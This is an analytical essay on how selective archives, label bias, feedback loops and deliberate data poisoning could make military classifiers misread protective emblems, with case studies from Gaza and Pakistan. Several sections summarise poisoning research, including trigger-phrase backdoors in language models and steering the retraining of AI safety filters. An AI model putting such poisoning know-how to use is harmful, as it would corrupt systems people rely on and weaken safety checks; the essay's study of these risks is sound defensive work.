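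The first condition is hard to meet because the selection probabilities have to come from outside the archive. Suppose an engineer knows only that the archive holds 50 of the 1,000 marked vehicles and 5,000 of the 10,000 unmarked ones, and therefore counts each marked vehicle 20 times and each unmarked one twice. Hostile vehicles still make up 20% of the marked group and 10% of the unmarked group, and w is still +0.81, because the archive over-represents hostile vehicles within each group. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weighting by the model's input alone also failed to prevent the reversal, while weighting by the true selection probabilities fixed it. An army could estimate those probabilities by filming at random hours and keeping all the footage.

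An archive with no uneventful ambulance trips fails the second condition because there are no trips to multiply. An archive with only a handful is not much better. If 3 of the 40 harmless ambulances were by chance speeding towards the front, they would count as 74. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), errors from this kind of correction can become excessively large when selection is severe.

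### Misuse that nobody detects

The opposite failure can occur in a complete archive. Suppose the army records every vehicle, but soldiers wave most marked ones through and catch only 2 of the 10 that are hostile. The army records the other 8 as harmless, so the archive lists 2 hostile marked vehicles and 998 harmless ones. As a result, w falls to −3.27, about twice as far below zero as it should be.

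Misuse could then become ten times as common with hardly any effect on the model. If there were 100 hostile marked vehicles alongside the 990 harmless ones, and still only 2 were caught, w would be −3.35 instead of the correct +0.65. The model would treat the mark as evidence that a vehicle is harmless when it should treat it as evidence that the vehicle is hostile, which would help attackers who use the mark.

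The error is in the labels, and nothing in the archive distinguishes the 8 impostors from the 990 genuine ambulances. Correcting the sample does not help, because the archive already contains every vehicle, so each one's chance of selection is 1 and each counts once.

*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) deals with the same problem in audits. A confirmed fraud is reliable, but a case labeled "not fraud" may still be fraudulent, because auditors may have missed the fraud or never looked. The paper's statistical model therefore includes a miss rate, which it assumes is the same for every case. In the vehicle example, an equal miss rate would hardly affect the weight on the mark. If soldiers missed 80% of hostile vehicles among both marked and unmarked vehicles, w would be −1.62. The weight is distorted when soldiers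 check marked vehicles less thoroughly than unmarked ones, as they may well do if they respect the emblem. Finding the miss rate for marked vehicles requires a thorough search of a random sample of them.

Hospital models have a similar weakness. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) report in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many researchers label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, a model trained on those labels can underestimate the first group's risk, and doctors who rely on it will test that group even less. Chang and colleagues showed by theory and simulation that unequal testing can make a model less accurate for some groups than others, though not when the groups are otherwise alike.

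One answer is to train only on people whom doctors have tested or vehicles that soldiers have searched. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) notes that this can in principle recover the true risks. But the ECG models were trained only on tested patients, and they failed because the doctors had used information that the models lacked. Unless soldiers choose at random which vehicles to search, an army that discards the unsearched ones may only replace the errors caused by undetected misuse with a bias caused by how soldiers chose the vehicles.

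### A wider definition of "hostile"

Labels also depend on what analysts are told to look for. Suppose their instructions define any vehicle that "supports" enemy forces as hostile, and that 200 of the 990 harmless marked vehicles were carrying wounded fighters to hospital. The marked group now has 210 hostile vehicles and 790 harmless ones, and w rises to +1.62, twice the weight that selective recording produced. This happens even though the army kept every record, the analysts followed their instructions, and those ambulances were using the emblem for its legal purpose. Press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza, raise a similar concern.

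Wrong labels for a group may do more damage than a shortage of examples. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two problems in seven public datasets. In one, a set of chest X-rays, a model trained on all the data detected disease at nearly the same rate in men and women, with a gap of 0.01. Removing every woman from the training data widened the gap to 0.06. Relabelling a fifth of the women's diseased X-rays as healthy widened it to 0.09, and relabelling all of them widened it to 0.48. This suggests that adding more ambulances to an archive won't help much if analysts label them by a bad definition. It doesn't show that selective recording is harmless, because the researchers removed people at random.

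A broad definition can also combine things that a camera can show with things that it can't. Schubert and colleagues also trained models on narrower diagnoses. Those trained on kinds of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients. One trained on unstable angina, which may not show up on an ECG, scored 0.31, and one trained on a category covering both scored 0.52, barely better than chance. "Supports the enemy" is a similar mixture, because it covers both a visible rifle and a driver's loyalties.

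### Retraining on the model's own output

Labelling footage by hand is slow, so an army might let the current model label some of the material for the next one. In the vehicle model from the first section, with a weight of −2 on the mark, the armed truck scored 0.62 and stayed below the threshold. If the system therefore labels the truck harmless, the next update lowers the weight on the mark from −2 to −2.062 and the weight on weapons by the same amount.

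The error can also grow in the other direction. With a weight of +2, a speeding ambulance scored 0.82. If the system labels the ambulance hostile, the model is trained on its own mistake, as in the first case, and the weight rises to 2.018.

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, studied this process mathematically for decisions such as college admissions, where applicants adapt to the previous model. Under their assumptions, the share of applicants the model accepts rises with every round of retraining and approaches 100% if human labels are scarce enough. In their experiments, one human label for every 20 from the model was often few enough. The same drift would do more harm in a model that classifies vehicles on a road, because their applicants do become better qualified, while painting a cross on an armed truck doesn't make it less dangerous.

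A model can also shape its training data by directing where people look, even if it writes none of the labels. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model in which an officer visits one of two neighbourhoods each day and can discover crime only there. The neighbourhood is chosen at random in proportion to the crimes already on record. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the system eventually sends the officer to the second neighbourhood practically every day. Reports from residents reduce the effect but do not remove it. Similarly, if soldiers search mainly the vehicles that a classifier flags, and the classifier gives the mark a positive weight, they will find more of the misuse in marked vehicles and less of the hostility elsewhere. If the weight is negative, they will hardly search marked vehicles.

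The drift can be abrupt. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the people it accepts. The model has a single weight, and retraining on those cases alone pushes it straight to the highest value allowed.

Old records can also mislead a model. Just Security warns that "buried weights" from data on past car bombs could lead a model to treat a marked convoy as hostile, even in a war where car bombs are rare.

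### Planted records

An adversary can use any of these weaknesses on purpose. Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, added a small share of specially designed records to several standard datasets to make models judge people by their group. They tested four kinds of model and produced large gaps between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. They also proved that enough such records will make one simple type of classifier predict by group alone. In the vehicle example, only one vehicle in eleven carries a mark, so an army that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss a change in how the model treats marked vehicles.

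Those records carried false labels, and an adversary would need a way to get them into the data. Staging a scene for a drone is *clean-label poisoning*, in which every added example is correctly labeled. For example, an honest analyst will correctly label an armed truck with a painted cross as hostile.

The effect of such a scene depends on how the army collects the rest of its data. Suppose fighters stage 10 armed, marked trucks, which doubles the number of hostile marked vehicles and adds 0.69 to the weight, w, in either archive. In the complete archive, w rises from −1.65 to −0.96, and the cross remains a sign of safety. In the selective archive, w rises from +0.81 to +1.50, but careless collection had already turned the cross into a sign of danger before the fighters did anything. Experiments are needed to find out how few examples can shift a large network.

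### Learning the mark without seeing it

Hiding the mark from the model, for instance by blurring every red cross in the footage, may not remove its influence, because other features, called *proxies*, can stand in for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data omit skin colour but include postcodes, which may correlate with racial origin.

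Convoy movement could be a proxy for a protective mark. Suppose 80% of marked vehicles travel in convoys but only 2% of unmarked ones do, whether or not they are hostile. An engineer deletes the mark and trains a model with convoy movement as its only feature. The feature's weight is −1.04 when the model is trained on the complete records and +0.28 when it is trained on the selective archive. The missing ambulance trips have reversed the weight on convoy movement too, though less strongly than the weight on the mark, which this model never had as an input.

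A large network doesn't need a single feature as informative as this. It can combine many weak clues, such as the spacing between vehicles, their colour and regular stops at clinics, none of which would identify an ambulance alone. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much of this information other data contain by training a second classifier to guess the group from everything except the group label. For the chest X-rays, it guessed the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.998. Wrong labels did the most damage in datasets where the group was this easy to guess, and removing the strongest proxies reduced the damage. Nobody has published such a test on military footage, but an army could run one by blurring the crosses and training a classifier to guess which vehicles had a cross.

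Some proxies are useful in their own right, so removing them loses information. A vehicle's route, for example, may reveal both that it is an ambulance and that it is heading for an artillery position. If proxies are left in, medics who take the cross off their vehicles may still get the higher score that the model has learned for ambulances. Where undetected misuse has lowered the score instead, attackers may get the lower score without a cross by driving like an aid convoy.

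## How many misused examples does it take?

In the vehicle example, 10 staged trucks in an archive of 11,000 vehicles moved the weight on the red cross from −1.65 to −0.96. That model has one weight for the mark, so the effect can be calculated directly. For a large network, researchers have to add a known number of misleading examples, train the model and measure what changes. No one seems to have published such an experiment on an emblem classifier, so the evidence comes from spam filters, photo classifiers and language models. Some of those experiments found clear effects after one to three examples, and others found almost none after 50,000.

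Part of this spread depends on how one measures quantity. The *count* is the number of misleading examples, and the *share* is their fraction of all training data. The staged trucks have a count of 10 and a share of 0.09%. Fighters can influence the count directly, but the share also depends on how much other footage the army keeps.

### Spam written in ordinary words

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. They filled spam messages with words common in legitimate mail. The messages were correctly labeled as spam, but training on them led the filter to associate ordinary words with spam. This is clean-label poisoning, like the staged trucks.

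The researchers began with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages made up much more than 1% of the text, because a single one could contain 90,000 different words. When they were 2% of the messages, they held 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block individual messages, such as a rival company's bid for a contract. They changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages and correctly guessing only 30% of the words in each target.

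The filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means spam. Leaving out an adjustment for words with few examples, the formula is:

word score = share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word)

Suppose the word "catheter" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in no spam, so its score is 0. After 101 attack messages containing the word, it appears in 2% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, and its score is 0.66. If the attack messages also contain "meeting", which already appears in 2,500 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.17 to 0.19. A few bad examples can reverse the meaning of a rare word because there are so few legitimate examples to outweigh them.

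### Errors in one group

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to make a model fail on one subgroup while still working on the others. A model trained on their poisoned examples misclassifies ordinary members of the subgroup without needing a hidden trigger, much as a corrupted emblem classifier would misclassify real, unaltered ambulances.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes and cats. Adding 126 poisoned examples to 25,000 clean ones raised the error rate in one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy on other photographs stayed about the same. Another experiment used a model that classified faces by gender. Adding 29 poisoned examples to its 7,000 clean training images raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

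Those figures come from badly affected subgroups. Jagielski and colleagues also used census records to predict people's incomes, and set the number of poisoned records in proportion to the size of each subgroup, which had between 10 and 100 members. When they added as many poisoned records as there were genuine ones, the error rate rose by 47 percentage points in the worst-hit subgroup, but by only 15 points on average across the ten worst-hit. Doubling the number of poisoned records raised that average to 16 points.

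The poisoned examples carried false labels, so these experiments are closer to altering an archive than to staging a scene. They also suggest that distinct groups are easier targets. When the researchers grouped CIFAR-10 photographs by the similarity of their raw pixels, error rose by an average of 19 points in the five most affected groups. When they grouped photographs by how similarly the last layers of a trained network represented them, the rise was 33 points. Vehicles with a large cross on the roof might well form such a group.

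### One, three or five images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested much smaller numbers of examples in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, and kept every label correct. They took three standard image collections with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each, picked one category, such as the handwritten digit zero, and added a visual pattern to a few of its images. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that category rose by more than 0.1.

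For the strongest pattern, a layer of random noise over the whole image, this happened significantly more often after one to three training examples. The researchers found the effect in all three collections and for both categories tested in each, using five separately trained networks. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. Accuracy on images with the pattern began to fall more noticeably at around 10 to 100 examples. A handful of examples can therefore shift a network's probabilities before many of its final answers change.

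The networks learned the added pattern even though they could have recognised each zero by its shape. Similarly, a visible rifle on a truck in a staged scene doesn't ensure that a network will ignore the cross.

The researchers also tested natural settings, such as autumn leaves or water, using a collection of about 56,000 photographs. In each trial they removed every training photograph with one setting, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. For example, if the only autumn photographs showed aeroplanes, the network might label a bear in an autumn forest as an aeroplane. Ten photographs, less than 0.02% of the training data, had a significant effect in five of nine trials.

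These trials resemble an army archive with no records of uneventful ambulance trips. Because Yang and colleagues had removed all the other autumn photographs, the network never saw an autumn bear during training. The experiment shows how little evidence is enough when nothing contradicts it, but we can infer less from it about an archive with hundreds of ordinary ambulance trips.

### Language models and the figure of 250

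In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a larger language model takes proportionally more poisoned data, as many researchers had assumed. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

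The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in *fine-tuning*, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

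Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and later work supports that caution. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports an attempt to plant a more complex behaviour in an agent, a model that carries out tasks as well as producing text. Neither 2,500 nor 50,000 poisoned documents were enough. By the end of training, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even when one success in 32 attempts counted. The figure was 20% when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the data, ten times the share of the 50,000 documents. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

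In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a different agent behaviour across 161 fine-tuning runs. The behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. The poisoned share of the data did affect whether the behaviour stayed confined to its trigger.

The choice of examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. So even if one set of poisoned examples does no harm in a test, another set of the same size might.

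So 250 is not a general threshold, but for a given behaviour and type of example, more clean data may give little protection.

### Experiments with much larger doses

Two recent studies are relevant to corrupted emblems but say little about small quantities. The first is the attack on fairness by Chan and Tong. The simple classifier in their theorem is naive Bayes, which calculates a score for each possible label by multiplying three things:

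1. how common the label is
2. how common the person's group is among records with that label
3. how common each of the person's other features is among those records

The classifier then picks the label with the higher score. In the poisoned records, one group always has the favourable label and the other the unfavourable one. The attacker balances the two labels, so the first factor stops mattering. The other features in the poisoned records are unrelated to the label, so the third factor eventually stops mattering too. That leaves the group, whose influence grows with every poisoned record until it decides every case.

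The proof describes what happens as the number of records grows without limit, but it doesn't give a number that would be enough. Progress towards that limit can be slow. For example, if one group makes up 40% of the records with a certain label, and the attacker doubles that set by adding only people from the other group, the first group still makes up 20%.

Chan and Tong's main table of results comes from adding as many poisoned records as there were clean ones, although they describe their attack as injecting a small fraction of poisoned data. With that much poisoned data, accuracy fell by at least 18 percentage points in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. An army would probably notice a drop that large even if it checked only overall accuracy.

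In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) took images of a kind the model had no category for and labelled them all as one of the known categories. The model learned to treat that kind as part of the chosen category. They suggest that such an attack could make a "foe" pass as a "friend". The models put 93.4% of new images of that kind into the chosen category on CIFAR-10, and 77.2% on a second collection. Accuracy on the known categories fell by only 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

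The researchers relabelled every training image of the hidden kind, which in CIFAR-10 is a tenth of the data. This is similar to an army recording every armed truck with a painted cross as a medical vehicle. The result shows that a model can learn such an error while still doing well on its usual test, but the researchers never tried relabelling fewer images.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies safety filters for language models that are retrained on reported attacks, which is closer to the army's habit of retraining on recent misuse. It found that an attacker can steer this retraining to make a filter flag a whole harmless subject, even when only 1% of the training data is poisoned.

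### When more clean data helps

More clean data weakens a false link only if some of it contradicts the link. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned examples taught a model to answer harmful questions when a trigger phrase was present. For each one, they included an example in which the model refused a harmful question without the phrase. They increased the number of harmless requests from 1,000 to 100,000, but none of these showed the model refusing a harmful question with the phrase present, so training on them would have done little to weaken the link. This explanation is an inference from the design, but it fits the result.

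Unlike a secret phrase, a red cross appears on genuine ambulances every day. In the vehicle model, only those honest examples dilute the misuse. The table shows how many more hostile marked vehicles are needed to turn the weight on the cross from negative to positive. As before, 1% of the marked vehicles and 5% of the unmarked ones are hostile at the start.

| Marked vehicles in the archive | Unmarked vehicles | Extra hostile marked vehicles needed | Their share of the archive |
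|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 43 | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 43 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 422 | 2.07% |

The number of misused examples needed to corrupt the classifier rises about tenfold when the archive has ten times as many marked vehicles, but doesn't change when it has ten times as many unmarked ones. The share of marked vehicles that are hostile therefore matters a great deal, and an engineer should check it. Someone who looks only at the whole archive will conclude that the count matters and the share doesn't, as in the language-model experiments. An accurate statement that misuse makes up 0.04% of the archive can therefore be falsely reassuring.

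If the only marked vehicle in the archive is hostile, every pass through the data raises the weight on the cross and no example lowers it, so the weight keeps growing for as long as training continues. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri found a similar jump in a mathematical model of their image experiments, where the effect appeared as soon as the share of patterned images rose above zero.

When most marked vehicles are harmless, it also takes far fewer added examples to make the cross look dangerous than to make it look safer with correctly labelled ones. In the complete archive, the 10 staged trucks doubled the odds that a marked vehicle is hostile. Halving the original odds would take 990 more harmless marked vehicles.

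### What makes a mark easy to learn

The mark's rarity matters most, because a classifier trained on few examples of honest use has little to correct a false link. A small aid organisation's logo may therefore be more vulnerable to this than the red cross. An archive could easily contain three trucks with that logo, all filmed after thieves had taken them.

The mark also has to stand out. In experiments by Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, networks generally learned noise spread over the whole image more easily than a small shape in one place. They explain this in a mathematical model using a *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared strength of the pattern divided by how much that part of the image normally varies. A visually simple mark can therefore still be hard to learn if it covers only a few pixels. The ratio is higher for a cross across a tent roof in clear weather than for one on an ambulance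 door seen through dust from high altitude.

A network learns a pattern more easily when it looks the same in every example, because each one reinforces the same link. The added pattern in those experiments was identical every time, although the networks still learned it when the training software shifted the images around. Treaties standardise the shape and colours of the distinctive emblems, which helps both soldiers and classifiers recognise them. PRESS markings vary more in lettering and size, so a network may need more examples to treat them as the same thing. This is an inference, since the researchers left varying patterns for future work.

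The number of examples needed also depends on what the model has to do in response. Training language models to produce gibberish took 250 documents, while the complex agent behaviour barely appeared after 50,000. An emblem classifier only has to raise or lower a threat score when a cross is present, which is a simple change.

### How far the results apply to emblem classifiers

The image experiments are the best guide to a classifier trained on drone footage, and the spam experiment is the best guide to correctly labelled misuse. Both suggest that a few cases of misuse could affect the classifier if the archive has almost no honest examples of the mark. A reasonable guess for such an archive is between a handful and a few dozen. If the archive contains thousands of ordinary ambulance trips, the number is probably in the hundreds or more. These estimates depend heavily on the invented vehicle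 model, and a real network could respond quite differently.

A classifier trained on military footage may be somewhat harder to corrupt, because the footage is messier than a collection of handwritten digits and crosses in it will often be small or partly hidden. Later honest footage may also undo some of the damage. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned language model on clean text, the effect gradually weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. The poisoned examples were also less effective when the researchers packed many of them into each training step. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the link. If so, a single burst of misuse might do less damage than the same amount spread over months.

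On the other hand, one incident can produce many examples. A drone that films at 25 frames per second records 1,500 frames of a truck in a minute. If the software treats each frame as a separate example, a minute of footage of one armed truck with a painted cross provides more examples than 1,000 ambulances photographed once each. The frames are nearly identical, so they are unlikely to have as much effect as pictures of 1,500 different trucks, but nobody knows how much smaller the effect is. An army should at least count incidents as well as frames.

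An army could also measure the effect directly. Engineers would add 1, 10 or 100 recorded cases of misuse to separate copies of the archive, train several models on each copy and compare their threat scores for genuine ambulances left out of training. This test requires spare footage of ordinary ambulance trips, which an army that saves mainly incidents may not have.

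## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

No public case shows the whole sequence from misuse of an emblem, through a trained classifier, to an attack on a genuine medic, but several show parts of it. A filter for abusive comments learned to treat harmless words as signs of abuse. Israeli intelligence officers have described a targeting system in Gaza whose training data counted rescue workers as militants. Parents in Pakistan turned away from vaccinators after a spy agency used vaccination as a cover. Near Rafah, in southern Gaza, Israeli soldiers killed fifteen people in a series of attacks on rescue vehicles, and the military then said Hamas had misused ambulances.

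### Words that a filter took for abuse

The clearest case is a classifier, unrelated to war, that scored comments by how toxic, or abusive, they were. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon and colleagues, 2018) reports that it gave high scores to harmless statements in which people mentioned that they were gay. Its training data were comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, labelled by human raters. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments.

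Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 comments were toxic. Then 300 toxic comments and 200 harmless ones contained the word, so 60% of the comments with the word were toxic, against about 10% of the rest. In the simple vehicle model, a feature with those figures would get a weight of about +2.6. The weight would be the same even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly.

Dixon and colleagues repaired the filter by adding harmless text containing the affected words, taken from Wikipedia articles. This narrowed the gap without making the filter noticeably worse overall. With the figures above, bringing the word's weight to zero would take about 2,600 more harmless comments containing it, or 13 for each one already there. Encyclopaedia articles are free and plentiful, but an army that hasn't saved footage of ordinary ambulance trips has no similar stock of harmless examples.

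Nobody had attacked this filter. The people who wrote the abusive comments wanted to hurt other people, and the effect on the classifier was a by-product. The same would be true of fighters who use an ambulance to get through a checkpoint. But the word was not a protective mark, and a wrong score might hide a comment, whereas a wrong judgment about an ambulance could kill the people inside.

### Rescue workers in Lavender's training data

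+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in Gaza to find suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the article's sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people.

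One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Civil defence workers fight fires, drive ambulances and dig people out of rubble. In Gaza they worked for a ministry that Hamas ran, but that alone doesn't make them members of an armed group.

The source worried that Lavender would learn how civil defence workers communicate and then look for the same habits in everyone else. A few wrong labels could have a large effect because there are so few civil defence workers. In an invented example, the army lists 5,000 known militants, of whom 250 are really civil defence workers who call an emergency dispatcher several times a day. If one person in 1,000 in the whole population does this, the habit is about 50 times as common on the list as off it. A classifier would treat it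 as a strong sign of militancy, even though 95% of the names on the list are correct.

Another officer, B., said that at times the army defined an operative more broadly, and the machine then "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". The army may have relabelled people and retrained the system, which would alter its weights. Or it may only have lowered the score threshold for becoming a target, so that civil defence workers who had scored just below it now qualified. B. also said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold exposes more people to attack but doesn't corrupt what the classifier has learned.

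The army had approved wide use of Lavender after checking a random sample of several hundred of its targets and finding 90% of them correct. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 errors. However, the article describes the test in one place as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", and in another treats the errors as people outside Hamas's military wing. If the checkers used the same broad definition as the training labels, they would have counted a marked civil defence worker as a correct target, and the test could not have shown that the definition was wrong.

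The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denies all this. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify each target. Sources told +972 Magazine that for suspected junior militants the only check was whether the target was a man, and B. spent about 20 seconds on each.

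The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation that Human Rights Watch examined. The head of AI at the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The presentation supports the claim that such a system existed, but the claim about civil defence workers still depends on the anonymous officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) isn't independent confirmation, since it drew on the same six officers' accounts. It notes that those accounts don't specify what kinds of data were used to train the algorithm.

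The presentation described *positive-unlabelled learning*, which auditors can use when they trust their confirmed frauds but not their "not fraud" labels. The method uses a list of confirmed cases to find similar ones among everybody else. It can still work when militants are missing from the list, but it has no built-in way to correct for civilians who are on it. If the source is right about the training data, the error was in that list, which contains the only labels the method assumes are correct.

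The legal scholar Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, argues that widening the category in this way undermines the duty to distinguish civilians from lawful targets. Her conclusion depends on the reports being accurate, and the public evidence supports only that conditional conclusion. If they are accurate, an army corrupted its own labels for a protected group without an enemy planting anything. Nothing in the reports suggests that Lavender searched for emblems.

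### A sham vaccination campaign

People also learn from misuse, and economists have measured one such reaction. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, hoping to collect DNA from children in the compound where it suspected Osama bin Laden was hiding. The Guardian exposed the operation that July. This gave the Pakistani Taliban, who had campaigned against vaccines since the early 2000s, a real case to cite. They issued religious edicts that accused health workers of routinely spying for the United States, and claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslim girls.

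Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect on vaccination with a method called difference-in-differences. They compared children born before and after the news broke, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties at the 2008 election. They expected parents in high-support districts to be more receptive to the Taliban's message. The calculation is:

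effect = (after − before, in high-support districts) − (after − before, in low-support districts)

In an invented example where coverage fell from 70% to 55% in one kind of district and from 80% to 78% in the other, the estimated effect would be −15 − (−2) = −13 percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage.

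In the real data, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to those at the 10th. In a summary of the research, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann report that each additional standard deviation of support (a measure of how much districts differ) went with a 9–13% larger decline in the likelihood that a child had received a first dose. Their earlier working paper had put this at 12–20%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis.

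Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used official records to check whether vaccination had fallen because vaccinators stopped visiting high-support districts, perhaps because it had become dangerous. They found that the number of vaccination drives, the number of children targeted and the availability of health facilities had not changed differently in those districts than in others. The two kinds of district had also followed similar trends before the news broke. Parents became less likely to consult formal health workers when their children fell ill, and vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, as one would expect if parents believed the sterilisation rumour.

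This is good evidence that misuse of a medical role can make people distrust medics who had no part in it. The news was accurate, so in the terms of the earlier sections it was a correctly labelled example. But the study doesn't show that this one example was enough, because the Taliban repeated the story and added false ones, and Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann attribute the decline to the disclosure and the propaganda together. The study also doesn't show how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole, because it compares districts with each other.

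Such rumours could affect a classifier indirectly, through the analysts who label its training footage. An analyst who has heard many stories about ambulances full of weapons may be quicker to label a doubtful ambulance as hostile. The Pakistani study doesn't test this, and parents who refuse a vaccine are making a different decision from a soldier or an analyst.

### The killings near Rafah

Before dawn on 23 March 2025, Israeli soldiers lying in ambush beside a road in Tel al-Sultan, near Rafah, fired on a Palestine Red Crescent ambulance. About an hour later they fired on a convoy of ambulances and a fire truck that had come to find it, and then on a UN vehicle. According to UN News' *UN relief chief demands ‘answers and justice’ following killings of first responders* (2025), they killed eight Red Crescent medics, six civil defence workers and a UN employee.

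It is unclear whether the soldiers disregarded the emblem because they believed that Hamas misused it. The military changed its explanation several times. The table draws on the military's statements and on the chronology in Earshot and Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Executions of Palestinian Aid Workers and Efforts to Conceal Evidence* (2026), an investigation by two research groups that reconstruct events from sound, images and maps.

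| Date | The military's account |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2025 | Soldiers fired on ambulances and fire trucks after identifying them as "suspicious vehicles" |
| 2 April 2025 | "Terrorists abusing medical vehicles" approached without headlights or emergency signals |
| 5 April 2025 | The statement about the lights was wrong; the convoy seemed threatening because it stopped beside a Hamas vehicle |
| 20 April 2025 | The officer in command did not at first recognise the vehicles as ambulances |
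| 19 August 2026 | The shooting raises a reasonable suspicion of criminal misconduct |

Misuse is most prominent in the second version, the IDF's *The Incident on March 23rd* (2025), which puts it in the title. The later inquiry, the IDF's *Summary of the Examination Into the Incident Involving Rescue Teams and Vehicles* (2025), mentions only as background that Hamas had repeatedly used ambulances to carry fighters and weapons. Its explanation of the shooting doesn't depend on such misuse, because a commander who fails to recognise an ambulance can't be distrusting its emblem. The inquiry also found that other ambulances had passed the ambush unharmed that night, which suggests the soldiers didn't generally believe ambulances were hostile.

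*Admitting ‘errors,’ IDF fires officer over killing of 15 rescue workers* (Fabian, 2025) gives a fuller timeline of the inquiry's findings, which suggests a different kind of error. At 3:57 the soldiers mistook the first ambulance for a Hamas police vehicle and fired on it, killing two of the three people inside. They questioned the survivor and identified him as a Hamas operative. By morning, further checks had convinced the military that he wasn't one, and it released him. In the meantime the soldiers were expecting more fighters. At 5:06 drone operators warned of a suspicious convoy because they couldn't tell that the vehicles were ambulances. The vehicles stopped about 20 metres from some of the soldiers, and rescuers ran out towards the first ambulance.

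According to this account, a wrong identification at 3:57 became a reason for another at 5:06. A classifier retrained on its own output can go wrong in the same way. The behaviour that alarmed the soldiers was also normal for ambulance crews, who drive fast, stop beside casualties and get out quickly.

The Red Crescent rejects the inquiry's account. A video from a dead paramedic's phone shows the ambulances with their lights on, and the Red Crescent's president, Younis Al-Khatib, asked how the soldiers could claim not to have seen them. The head of the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation said the medics wore emblems and their ambulances were clearly marked. UN officials who helped recover the bodies also described clearly marked vehicles and workers still in uniform.

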